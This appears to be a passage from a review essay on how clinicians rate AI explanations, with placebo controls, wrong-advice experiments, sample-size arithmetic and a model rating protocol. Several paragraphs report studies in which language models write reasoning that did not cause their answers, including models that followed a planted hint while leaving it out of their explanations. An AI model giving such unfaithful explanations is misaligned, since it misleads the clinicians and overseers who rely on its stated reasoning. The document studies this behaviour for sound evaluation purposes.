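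The citation study by Chanda and colleagues is the clearest warning against assuming that expertise protects physicians from misleading explanations. Of its 46 physicians, 33 had at least four years of experience after residency. Unlike the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, they answered many questions correctly on their own (70.8%), but they lost most of those correct answers when the citations seemed to support a wrong one.

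Expertise probably helps people notice bad advice, but these studies can't show how much, because they also differ in how hard the task was, how good the AI was and how often it made mistakes. A fairer test would use cases that experts and beginners get right equally often on their own, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

Explanations may also help experts in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study gained 17.7 points in accuracy with written reasons and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But with written reasons, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI (correlations of 0.49 versus 0.08). A physician who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, but the experiment allowed neither.

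Expert ratings didn't predict which written explanations would help these physicians. Three dermatologists graded each explanation for correctness and informativeness, and Xu and colleagues used the grades to separate good explanations from poor ones. Good and poor explanations helped the physicians by a similarly small amount.

### What ratings are still good for

Ratings are much easier to collect than experiments on decisions are to run. In the melanoma follow-up, the average improvement with explanations was about 0.29 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. A new study would need about 95 dermatologists for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and few teams could recruit that many for every early version of an explanation. Measuring the effect of wrong advice is even harder, since each clinician sees only a few of the AI's mistakes. Even with 116 clinicians,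 the first melanoma study couldn't establish whether explanations increased agreement with wrong diagnoses.

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this cost and the risk that realistic experiments slow progress. They recommend using ratings to supplement measures of performance. Ratings and comments are especially useful early on, when developers can still fix obvious problems. One participant in the ultrasound study complained that the heat maps and boxes often had nothing to do with the image. A developer could learn this from a few clinicians in an afternoon, before paying for a reader study.

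Ratings can also be more informative when the question is specific. The dermatology physicians' judgments about citations helped predict whether the AI's answers were right, probably because the physicians could compare the sources with the answers. Clinicians have nothing comparable to check when they are asked a general question about trust.

Finally, an explanation can't improve decisions if clinicians refuse to use the system. In the Taiwanese survey reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, physicians who found AI results easier to understand were also more willing to use AI in practice. The ultrasound study shows why researchers should measure this willingness separately from accuracy. The model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error by a third, but their agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms at work fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 during the study.

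## Tests with random, wrong or unfaithful explanations

Researchers can also test what a rating measures by having people rate explanations they know are worthless. Suppose clinicians give a model's real highlights an average of 2.1 out of 3, and randomly chosen highlights 2.0. Nearly all of the 2.1 must then come from something other than what the highlights reveal about the model. The clinicians may like seeing any highlights, or they may be grading the prediction instead of the explanation.

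Drug trials use placebos for the same reason. With one group that sees no explanation, one that sees a worthless explanation and one that sees a real one, a researcher can separate two effects:

effect of having an explanation = placebo − none

effect of its content = real − placebo

A study that compares real explanations only with no explanation measures the combined effect of an explanation's content and of showing any explanation at all. In Mullenbach and colleagues' study, the word search that scored as well as CAML's attention was a similar kind of control because it had no connection to any model.

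If raters score random explanations as highly as real ones, their scores contain no information about the model. A preference for the real ones does not show that the scores are informative, because raters may just be rejecting random highlights that look implausible.

### Explanations without content

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took its idea from a 1978 experiment at a library copy machine. A researcher with a few pages to copy asked to go first. 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason.

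Eiband and colleagues tested whether software can have the same effect. Thirty people used an app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw placebo explanations (the app needs these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and one saw real explanations about calories and nutrients.

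| Out of 10 people per group | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are too small to show whether real explanations did better than placebos. The placebo also had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so the promise may have persuaded them.

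In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) ran a larger test with online workers, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, while a simple model was right 87% of the time. Some workers saw the model's prediction with a heat map of its ten most important words, and others saw the prediction with ten words highlighted at random.

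Lai and Tan define trust as the share of predictions that people follow, so their measure is closer to reliance than to stated trust. The workers followed 78.7% of predictions with the real heat map and 73.4% with the random one. The paper's accuracy figures imply that workers who saw only the prediction followed about 65%. Random highlights therefore produced more than half of the increase over prediction alone. The content of the heat map also mattered, since the difference between real and random highlights was significant (p < 0.001).

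Following the model more often helped here because the model was much more accurate than the workers. The published figures imply that workers who saw random highlights were right at least 67% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those who saw only the prediction. A placebo explanation can therefore improve decisions as well as ratings, and researchers who ran a reader study without a placebo group would credit the improvement to the explanation.

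Even workers who read that the model was about 50% accurate followed it more often than workers who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the message added that the model was right 5 out of 10 times.

Worthless explanations don't always raise trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, which were plausible but had little connection to how the AI worked. The participants tended to stick with their own intuitions.

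The results may differ because people can see what is in a photograph and have opinions about songs, but have almost no basis for judging whether a hotel review is fake. If so, bad explanations would fool clinicians more easily on the cases where they most need help than on cases they could solve alone.

Language models that replace human raters may have a similar weakness. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had two language models judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written explanation. The explanations didn't make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks, but they did raise the judges' confidence. A placebo control indicated that the presence of text caused the increase, not its content. In one experiment, however, adding the explanation to the data it summarized raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of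 5, which was not significant.

### Chest X-rays with wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested real explanations of varying quality on 85 doctors and medical students. All had training in reading chest X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right for 70% of the images. Participants said whether the finding was absent, maybe present or definitely present, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the AI was right.

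Three radiologists had already judged whether each piece of advice was correct and how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation insightful if its quality matches the correctness of the advice, meaning that correct advice has a good explanation or wrong advice has a poor one. They call it deceptive if the two don't match, as when an AI correctly suggests pneumonia but points to the wrong part of the lung, or wrongly suggests pneumonia but accurately describes a shadow that would fit it.

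Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text explanations alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most harmful combination was wrong advice with a largely correct text explanation, which made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

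Their preferences showed the opposite pattern. The second column below gives estimated accuracy in the insightful cases, calculated from the differences in the paper.

| | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Accuracy with insightful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 76.5% |
| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 83.6% |
| Advice only | 2.98 | 77.3% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 79.1% |

A developer who followed the ranking would choose text alone, which was the least accurate option in these cases and also did worse than either condition with heat maps when the AI was wrong. Participants also thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. They rated text highest on all five characteristics in the questionnaire, including whether it was clear how the AI had reached its diagnosis.

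The text revealed little about how the model reached its prediction, because the text generator received the predicted finding as an input and had learned from radiologists' reports to describe evidence for it. It wrote the text after the decision, just as GPT-4 wrote reasons for another model's predictions in Hou and Wang's survey. Such a generator can also produce evidence for a wrong finding.

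The heat maps were sometimes useful because they were inaccurate. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated the heat map as more useful if it contained less correct information. For example, if an AI suggests pneumonia but highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. The question allowed for this because it asked about deciding whether the AI was right *or wrong*. The ratings for single cases also carried some information, since participants gave higher ratings when their own answers were correct.

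Every image appeared in all four conditions, so the comparison between types of explanation is fairly solid. The comparison between good and poor explanations is weaker because they came from different images, some of which are harder than others. Only about 24 of the 80 images had wrong advice. Some differences were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps in insightful cases remained.

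A study of people without medical expertise suggests one reason why text is risky. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. The paper's figures imply these acceptance rates:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
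|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Arguments on both sides may help people notice mistakes, but each group had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so these differences are uncertain. Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw each response in isolation, as clinicians do when they score one explanation at a time.

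### Why reading isn't enough

Suppose two models are given the same chest X-ray, and both predict pneumonia and explain it with "opacity in the right lower lobe". The first model used the opacity, but the second used a mark in the corner from a portable scanner, which is a useful clue because hospitals often use those scanners for patients who are too ill to move. A radiologist sees the same image, prediction and explanation both times, so she has no basis for scoring the explanations differently. More expertise wouldn't help, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, because she can't see the computation behind the prediction.

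*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) applies this point to the checklists that many researchers now use to grade medical AI. A model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so the review argues that adding a faithfulness item to such a checklist can't work and that researchers have to intervene on the model instead. In the X-ray example, they could cover the mark and run both models again, and only the second model's prediction should change.

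### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

Afolabi and colleagues intervened by deletion. For each step of its reasoning, a language model had to quote the words in the exam question that supported the step. The researchers then removed one quotation at a time and asked again. They calculated

causal density = average share of steps whose removal changes the answer

and this was the source of their figure of about 10%.

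They also conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but their numbers don't support this. They compared the share of right answers that became wrong with the share of wrong answers that became right, and there were far more right answers to begin with. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Its results imply that removing a step made about 5% of the right answers wrong (four or five questions) and corrected about a third of the wrong ones (two or three questions). Accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

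Their other test is more convincing because the researchers knew what had caused the answer. They added a hint to each question, stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models switched to the hinted answer on 72% to 82% of questions. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations and almost none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. A physician who read an explanation that left out the hint would see only a medical argument for the wrong answer. In a hospital, the hint could be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter.

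In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on medical exam questions. In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer as before. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

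That figure probably overstates unfaithfulness. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. If a model ignores a patient's age because it doesn't matter, an explanation that leaves it out is faithful. The mountain sickness example is more worrying because the explanation misstates the question.

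Two further tests avoid this problem. The researchers deleted, reordered or altered steps in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. They also asked nine of the models to answer without any written reasoning, and the median accuracy was about the same. Accuracy on these questions evidently didn't depend on the written reasoning. But the questions were multiple-choice and most of the models were small, so written reasoning may matter more when a case takes many steps to solve.

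A correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Bolla and colleagues found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect answers. This may be partly because deletion tests can overstate unfaithfulness when clues are redundant.

### Good rationales that made predictions worse

High ratings can also fail to predict whether rationales are useful for training a model. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. GPT-5.4 wrote a rationale for each training case after seeing the record and the correct answer. Some of the small models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write a rationale before answering.

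A clinical expert rated a sample of the training rationales and found them medically accurate and faithful to the patients' records, with average ratings from 7.00 to 8.67. "Faithful" here means that the rationales contained no invented evidence, not that they described the evidence a model had used.

The study measured predictions by ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to someone who develops dementia than to someone who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Models trained on answers alone averaged 0.734. Models that wrote a rationale before answering averaged 0.604 with free text and 0.592 with a fixed series of steps. The best free-text model had 86 false alarms and 112 missed cases, compared with 26 and 98 for the best answer-only model.

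The order of the two parts turned out to matter a great deal. Su and colleagues trained further models on the same free-text rationales but put the answer first:

| ROC-AUC | Answer only | Rationale, then answer | Answer, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Their explanation is that GPT-5.4 had the correct answer when it wrote the training rationales. Each rationale therefore supported that answer, so a model could learn to read the answer off the rationale instead of working it out from the record. On a new patient, the model had to write its own rationale without being given the answer, and a misleading rationale could then lead to a wrong prediction. Putting the answer before the rationale avoids this.

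The study shows that an expert can rate rationales highly even though training models to write them before predicting makes the predictions worse. It doesn't show that the rationales were bad or useless, since average ROC-AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.648 when the researchers gave untrained models five worked examples with rationales. It also leaves open whether highly rated rationales are better for training than poorly rated ones, because no model was trained on poor rationales, which might have reduced accuracy even more.

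The expert also rated only the rationales that GPT-5.4 wrote with access to the answer. A clinician might have given lower ratings to the rationales that the small models wrote for new patients, which preceded the mistakes. The expert's sample may have been tiny, since all the average ratings are multiples of one sixth, which would fit as few as six rationales for men and six for women. The study didn't test whether any of the rationales would help a doctor.

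### What plausible explanations are good for

One reply to these findings is that a clinician often doesn't need to know how a model reached its answer. Suppose an AI warns that a patient is at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm and cites a potassium level of 6.8 that morning. The doctor can look up the result in seconds. She should act on it if it's there, whether or not the model used it, and if it's missing she has caught a mistake. The explanation is useful in both cases because it makes a specific claim that she can check.

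Xu, Gao and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, but note that it may still help a reader check that answer. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' citation study did this kind of checking when they compared an AI's answers with its sources.

Checking can confirm that the potassium level is real, but an explanation can be accurate in every detail and still leave out the evidence against the diagnosis. In the chest X-ray experiment, accurate descriptions made wrong advice more persuasive. Checking also can't reveal a hidden shortcut. The radiologist who looks for an opacity in the right lower lobe will find one even if the model relied only on the mark from the portable scanner, and she won't learn that the model may miss pneumonia in patients who are well enough to walk to the X-ray department.

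## How study design shifts the scores, and how to limit it

A placebo explanation can expose a misleading score but doesn't prevent one. Scores also depend on which cases researchers include, which clinicians they ask, and details of wording and order that may look trivial.

### Which cases the clinicians see

Researchers can easily get high scores by explaining only correct predictions, as Wang and colleagues did, or by removing bad examples beforehand, as Hou and Wang did. Clinicians usually agree with correct predictions, and they tend to like explanations of predictions they agree with.

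In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues included cases that the AI model got wrong. Canadian neurosurgeons looked at brain scans of 25 patients and judged whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, which is very aggressive, or a lower-grade tumour. They then saw the model's answer and a heat map, and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgment. The model was wrong in 3 of the 25 cases, about the same error rate as on its full test set.

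The published averages for each case show that heat maps scored higher when the model was right (6.2 on average) than when it was wrong (5.3). One of the three errors may not be an error, because all 29 neurosurgeons who judged that scan gave the same diagnosis as the model, and the researchers question the official label. Without that case, the average for wrong predictions falls to 4.6.

Leaving out the errors would hardly have changed the overall average:

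inflation = share of wrong predictions × difference in average score = 0.12 × 0.9 ≈ 0.1

So when the model is accurate, an inflated average score matters less than not knowing how clinicians would have scored the explanations of its mistakes.

Even when the cases include model errors, these ratings seem to depend more on whether the clinician agrees with the model than on whether the model is right. Across the 25 cases, the average rating correlated at 0.60 with the share of neurosurgeons whose first diagnosis matched the model's. In one case the model was right, but only 19% of the neurosurgeons had made the same diagnosis. The heat map for that case received an average rating of 3.9, lower than the heat map for any of the model's three errors.

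Researchers should sample cases at random, without looking at the explanations first. A random sample from an accurate model contains few errors, so it helps to include extra ones and then weight the scores by the model's actual error rate. Suppose a study has 48 correct predictions with an average score of 2.0 and 24 wrong ones with an average of 1.4. The plain average is 1.8. If the model is right 90% of the time in practice, a hospital can expect an average of 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 1.94.

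### Who does the rating

A clinician who helped build a system knows what it is supposed to do and probably wants it to succeed. Few studies compare such insiders with outsiders, but the neurosurgeons' ratings show how much the choice of rater can matter. Among the 29 who rated every case, individual averages ranged from 1.04 to 10.00. The 18 who described themselves as interested in AI or excited about it gave an average of 7.2, while the six who were sceptical or not interested gave 3.4.

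That difference is about four times as large as the one between right and wrong predictions. The ratings may partly have shaped the attitudes, because Jin and colleagues asked about attitudes at the end of the survey, when disliking the heat maps might have made a neurosurgeon less interested in AI. But a researcher who recruits enthusiastic colleagues should still expect higher scores than a hospital would get from its whole staff. Volunteers may also be unusual, since only 35 of the 236 neurosurgeons and other eligible physicians the researchers contacted took part.

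Having the same raters score both methods removes the effect of some raters being more generous than others, but it doesn't stop raters who developed the new method from favoring it. The simplest remedy is to choose raters with no stake in the result. *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models*, a study of answers to bone cancer questions, used two specialists as raters, neither of whom had helped write the questions or test the models.

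Raters also need the right expertise for each question. Jin and colleagues could not recruit any radiologists, although the task was to read scans. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, cardiologists graded accuracy, completeness and three other aspects of answers about a heart disease, while nonspecialists graded only whether an answer addressed the question and would be useful in practice. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that some used raters with too much expertise, asking clinicians to judge how well patients would understand a text.

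### What raters hear beforehand

The neurosurgeons rated their trust in the AI three times: before they knew anything about it, after they saw its accuracy figures, and after they used it on the 25 cases. The average ratings were 5.31, 6.72 and 6.62 out of 10. If the researchers had asked only at the beginning and the end, they might have credited the heat maps with a 1.3-point increase that the accuracy figures had already produced.

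Accuracy figures are a legitimate reason to trust a model, but a favorable explanation of how a method works can act like a sales pitch. The physician in Wang and colleagues' study had approved of the model's way of reasoning before scoring it, and Hou and Wang described each technique in detail before showing its example. A clinician who has just read that a method finds the words that matter most may look for reasons to agree.

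Raters do need some instructions. Researchers can give them the same short, neutral description of every method and measure trust after they read it, so that the description's effect isn't attributed to the explanations. They can also let raters practise scoring without discussing the methods. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, three senior clinicians discussed two pilot cases to agree on what the grades meant, then scored the real cases independently.

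### Questions that suggest an answer

If a study asks how much an explanation "helps you trust" a prediction, an explanation that exposes a mistake gets no credit, even though exposing mistakes is one of the main things clinicians want from explanations. Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons when they would check a heat map. The most common first choice was when they doubted the AI's prediction (8 people), just ahead of building and calibrating their trust (7).

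Clinicians may also agree with a statement because it is worded favourably, so their agreement can mean little. In Hou and Wang's survey, more than half of the clinicians agreed that the attention highlights had broadened their perspective, but none of them ranked that method first.

A better question is "How much does this help you judge whether the prediction is right or wrong?", which is close to the one Kayser and colleagues used. Researchers who want to compare their results with older studies could ask half the raters the older question and half this one. They could then also measure how much the wording affects the scores.

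### Blinding, length and style

Blinding means that raters don't know which method produced an explanation. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies of medical language models. Only 41 reported blinding their raters, 20 reported that they had not, and most of the others didn't mention it.

Hiding the models' names can still leave room for bias if each model keeps the same label throughout. In *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis*, three doctors compared summaries labelled A, B and C, and each letter always stood for the same model. The doctors judged summaries for only four patients between them, so they had little chance to learn what to expect from each letter. With thirty patients, a doctor who disliked the first few summaries from B might start to expect the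 later ones to be bad. The bone cancer study avoided this problem by giving the answers random codes.

Clinicians can recognize a method by its style even when codes replace the methods' names. For example, one method may produce long, fluent paragraphs while another produces short lists. Length and fluency may also affect scores directly, since a longer explanation can look more thorough even if it adds nothing useful.

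Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of blinding in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*. Five physicians rated three language models' answers to real clinical questions, first knowing the source of each answer and then without knowing it. For the blinded part, the researchers gave all answers a similar layout, length and style. Median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90).

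This is weak evidence that blinding makes no difference. The physicians questioned the models themselves in the first part, while researchers prepared the answers in the second, and the two parts used different clinical questions. Either change could have cancelled out an effect of blinding. The researchers calculated that, if the differences had a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of 25 matched pairs could reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a point.

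The blinded part also included answers written by people, which scored significantly higher for reliability, new information and clarity. The physicians knew that one answer in each group of four came from a person. They may have preferred the human answers because those answers were better, or because they could tell that a person had written them. Asking the physicians to guess the source of each answer would have helped to separate these possibilities, because guesses no better than chance would have made recognition unlikely.

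The drawback of making every explanation look the same is that it changes what clinicians rate. If a hospital would show the long version, a study should test that version. Researchers can then record each explanation's length and check whether clinicians still prefer the same method when comparing explanations of similar length.

### Order, anchoring and fatigue

Some people choose the option on the left when they can't decide. Suppose a clinician makes thirty comparisons, with the new method always on the left. The clinician prefers the new method in ten, prefers the other method in ten, and can't decide in the remaining ten, but picks the left option in seven of those. The new method then wins 17 to 13, although the two are equally good. Pakull and colleagues found that language models acting as judges can have a strong position bias, but clinicians may be more or less susceptible.

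Randomly choosing which side each method's explanation appears on for each case stops a preference for one side from favouring one method. Researchers can also measure that preference by comparing how often a method wins on the left and on the right.

Earlier answers can influence later ones too, an effect called anchoring. Wang and colleagues' rankings are vulnerable to it because they came straight after the scores. Anchoring may also have affected the neurosurgeons' decisions. They changed 44 of 759 diagnoses (5.8%) after seeing the AI's prediction, but only 13 (1.7%) after seeing the heat map. Jin and colleagues say they can't tell whether the heat maps were unhelpful or the neurosurgeons were reluctant to change their minds again.

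A ranking can still be useful despite anchoring. Hou and Wang's participants also scored explanations before ranking them. They found explanations based on similar patients easier to understand than LIME highlights, but still ranked the similar-patient explanations last for use in practice. They could separate the two judgments partly because the questions were different. When both questions are about helpfulness, researchers should ask for the ranking first in a random half of the cases, or collect scores and rankings on different cases.

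Tired clinicians may skim or repeat the same grade. Wang and colleagues' form called for ten scores per case, so thirty cases meant 300 scores and thirty rankings. The neurosurgeons' survey took 30 to 40 minutes, which leaves less than 100 seconds per case for three diagnoses and a rating. One neurosurgeon gave all 25 heat maps a 10, and the average alone can't show whether that was enthusiasm, haste or boredom.

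Six neurosurgeons dropped out, four of them after two or three cases, so lack of interest is a more likely reason than exhaustion. Researchers can check for fatigue by recording how long each rating takes and repeating a few early cases near the end. Short sessions reduce fatigue, and showing each rater the cases in a different random order, as Jin and colleagues did, prevents it from affecting some cases more than others.

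### What 150 scores are worth

A physician who scores five rationales in each of thirty cases produces 150 scores, but they contain less information than 150 independent scores. Rationales for the same prediction tend to score alike, for example because the physician finds the prediction convincing or because all five come from the same poor list of associated terms. The usual correction is

effective number = total scores / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

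where m is the number of scores per case and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same case. With five scores per case and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 150 scores are therefore worth about 68 independent ones, and a correct confidence interval for the average is nearly 50% wider than one that ignores the problem.

The same 150 scores are worth more if they come from more cases:

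| Cases | Rationales per case | Effective number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 150 |
| 50 | 3 | 94 |
| 30 | 5 | 68 |
| 15 | 10 | 41 |

If scores within the same case have a correlation of 0.3, thirty cases can provide no more information than 30 / 0.3 = 100 independent scores, however many rationales clinicians score per case. The 0.3 is an assumption, since Wang and colleagues don't report this correlation.

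When a clinician scores two sets for the same case, the simplest solution is to total each set and analyse the thirty differences between the totals. Repeated ratings by the same person need similar care. Ben Shitrit and colleagues compared 75 blinded ratings with 75 unblinded ones and, according to the footnote to their table, used a test that treats all 150 as independent, although they came from five physicians. A model with separate terms for raters and cases, such as an ordinal regression, can account for both kinds of repetition.

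### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose clinicians truly prefer one method in 70% of the comparisons that have a winner. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

untied comparisons. If 27% of cases end in a tie, as in Wang and colleagues' study, that means about 64 cases. An exact sign test needs slightly more.

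Wang and colleagues had 22 untied cases. A study with that many would detect a true preference of 70% only about 31% of the time. The open-world reasons won 17 of the 22, the fewest wins that would be statistically significant. Because 17 of 22 is 77%, any significant win in a study this size would overestimate a true preference of 70%.

Detecting a weaker preference takes far more cases. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) report that doctors preferred a small medical model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o. If these figures compare the number of wins, the medical model won about 59% to 66% of the comparisons that had a winner. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 194 untied comparisons, or about 265 cases in total if the share of ties is the same.

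Small pilot studies are a risky basis for calculating sample size. Jin and colleagues ran a pilot with six residents and found that the AI's predictions improved accuracy by 1.3 standard deviations, which suggested that 13 participants would be enough. In the main study, the improvement was only about half as large, which by the same formula would have required about 50 participants, although the formula overestimates the number needed when the same people work with and without AI.

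### A model protocol

The following protocol compares a new method's rationale sets with an older method's. In one part, a clinician sees a single set, and in the other, a clinician compares two.

1. Draw 72 cases at random from the test data, 48 with correct predictions and 24 with wrong ones. Keep every case, however bad its explanation looks.
2. Recruit six clinicians who treat the condition and had no role in building the system. Give them a short, neutral introduction and two practice cases.
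3. Publish the analysis plan before the first rating. It should name the main outcome, the treatment of ties and the statistical model.
4. Assign three clinicians at random to judge each case in the first part. One sees the new set, one the old set, and one a control set of rationales chosen at random from the same pool. Each clinician answers the clinical question alone, after seeing the prediction, and again after seeing the rationales.
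5. Ask these clinicians to score each rationale from 0 to 3 by how much it helps them judge whether the prediction is right or wrong. Describe what every grade means, and add a separate box for misleading rationales.
6. Have the other three clinicians compare the new and old sets for that case in the second part, without names and with the sides chosen at random. They can answer that A is better, B is better, both are equally helpful or both are equally unhelpful. They also say whether each set is good enough to show to a doctor.
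7. Keep each session under an hour. Repeat four comparisons per clinician in a later session with the sides swapped, and finish by asking the clinicians to guess which method produced each of a few sets.
8. Publish one row of data for every judgment, with codes for the clinician and the case, the order, the time taken and the answer.

Each clinician scores explanations for 36 cases, then compares pairs of explanations for 36 different cases, so the scores can't anchor the comparisons. Scoring comes first because seeing the two methods side by side makes them easier to recognize. The 72 cases are slightly more than the 64 needed to detect a 70% preference, and three clinicians compare each pair so that the result depends less on any one person.

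The analysis plan matters because the rule for ties alone can decide whether a result like Wang and colleagues' is significant. Publishing the individual judgments lets others try a different analysis or find the source of an impossible average. Jin and colleagues published averages for each case and each neurosurgeon, which are enough to show how strongly ratings depended on agreement with the AI.

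The test of decisions is the weakest part of the protocol. Each type of set would get 72 decisions, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to about 48%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 decisions per type, and more if answers from the same clinician are similar. The test can therefore detect a very harmful explanation, but it can't replace a full reader study.

At three minutes per task, plus half an hour of practice, each clinician works for a little over four hours, and all six work for about 26 hours in total. Jin and colleagues paid each neurosurgeon 50 Canadian dollars for a survey of 30 to 40 minutes, which is 75 to 100 dollars an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' time would cost a moderate 2,000 to 2,600 Canadian dollars or so. Hou and Wang paid 15 to 25 US dollars an hour, but most of their participants were nurses. Finding willing clinicians may be harder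 than paying them. About 15% of those contacted joined the neurosurgeons' study, and at that recruitment rate a researcher would have to contact about forty people to recruit six.

### When only two clinicians are available

Two clinicians can't represent their profession, however many cases they review. They can still give useful evidence if both compare the same 64 cases, which takes each of them a little over three hours. Researchers should keep the wrong predictions, the random sides, the four possible answers and the question about whether each set is good enough, since these take little time. They can drop the first part, with its scores and decisions, and add ten comparisons between the new method and the control. If time is still too short, showing three rationales per set instead of five is better than cutting the number of cases.

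Researchers should report each clinician's results separately. If one clinician prefers the new method in 80% of cases and the other in 50%, an average of 65% describes neither of them. The clinicians can discuss their disagreements, but only after the researchers have saved the original answers.

### How published guidance compares

Guidance on explainable AI in medicine mostly concerns what to evaluate. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) discusses five criteria from the Clinical XAI Guidelines, which several of the researchers behind the neurosurgeons' study helped to develop. An earlier paper from the same group, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate requirements. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) also recommends assessing them independently and adds clinical relevance. For example,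 an explanation in a breast density test should point to the dense tissue.

Before recruiting anyone, Jin and colleagues tested 16 ways of making heat maps. They removed the parts of the scan that each method marked as most important and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell. They then showed the neurosurgeons only heat maps from the method that did best. The neurosurgeons' accuracy still rose only from 87.7% with the prediction alone to 88.5% with the heat maps, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers should run a test like this before asking clinicians for ratings, because ratings can't show whether the model relied on the parts of the scan that a heat map marks.

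DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with a large group of experts and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, covers the intended users, how the system fits into care, safety and human factors. These items are useful in a report on explanations, but the guideline omits interpretability and user trust, which are central to such a report. According to the news article *new reporting guidelines for healthcare ais released*, the experts excluded interpretability because a system's clinical value may not depend on it, and trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it.

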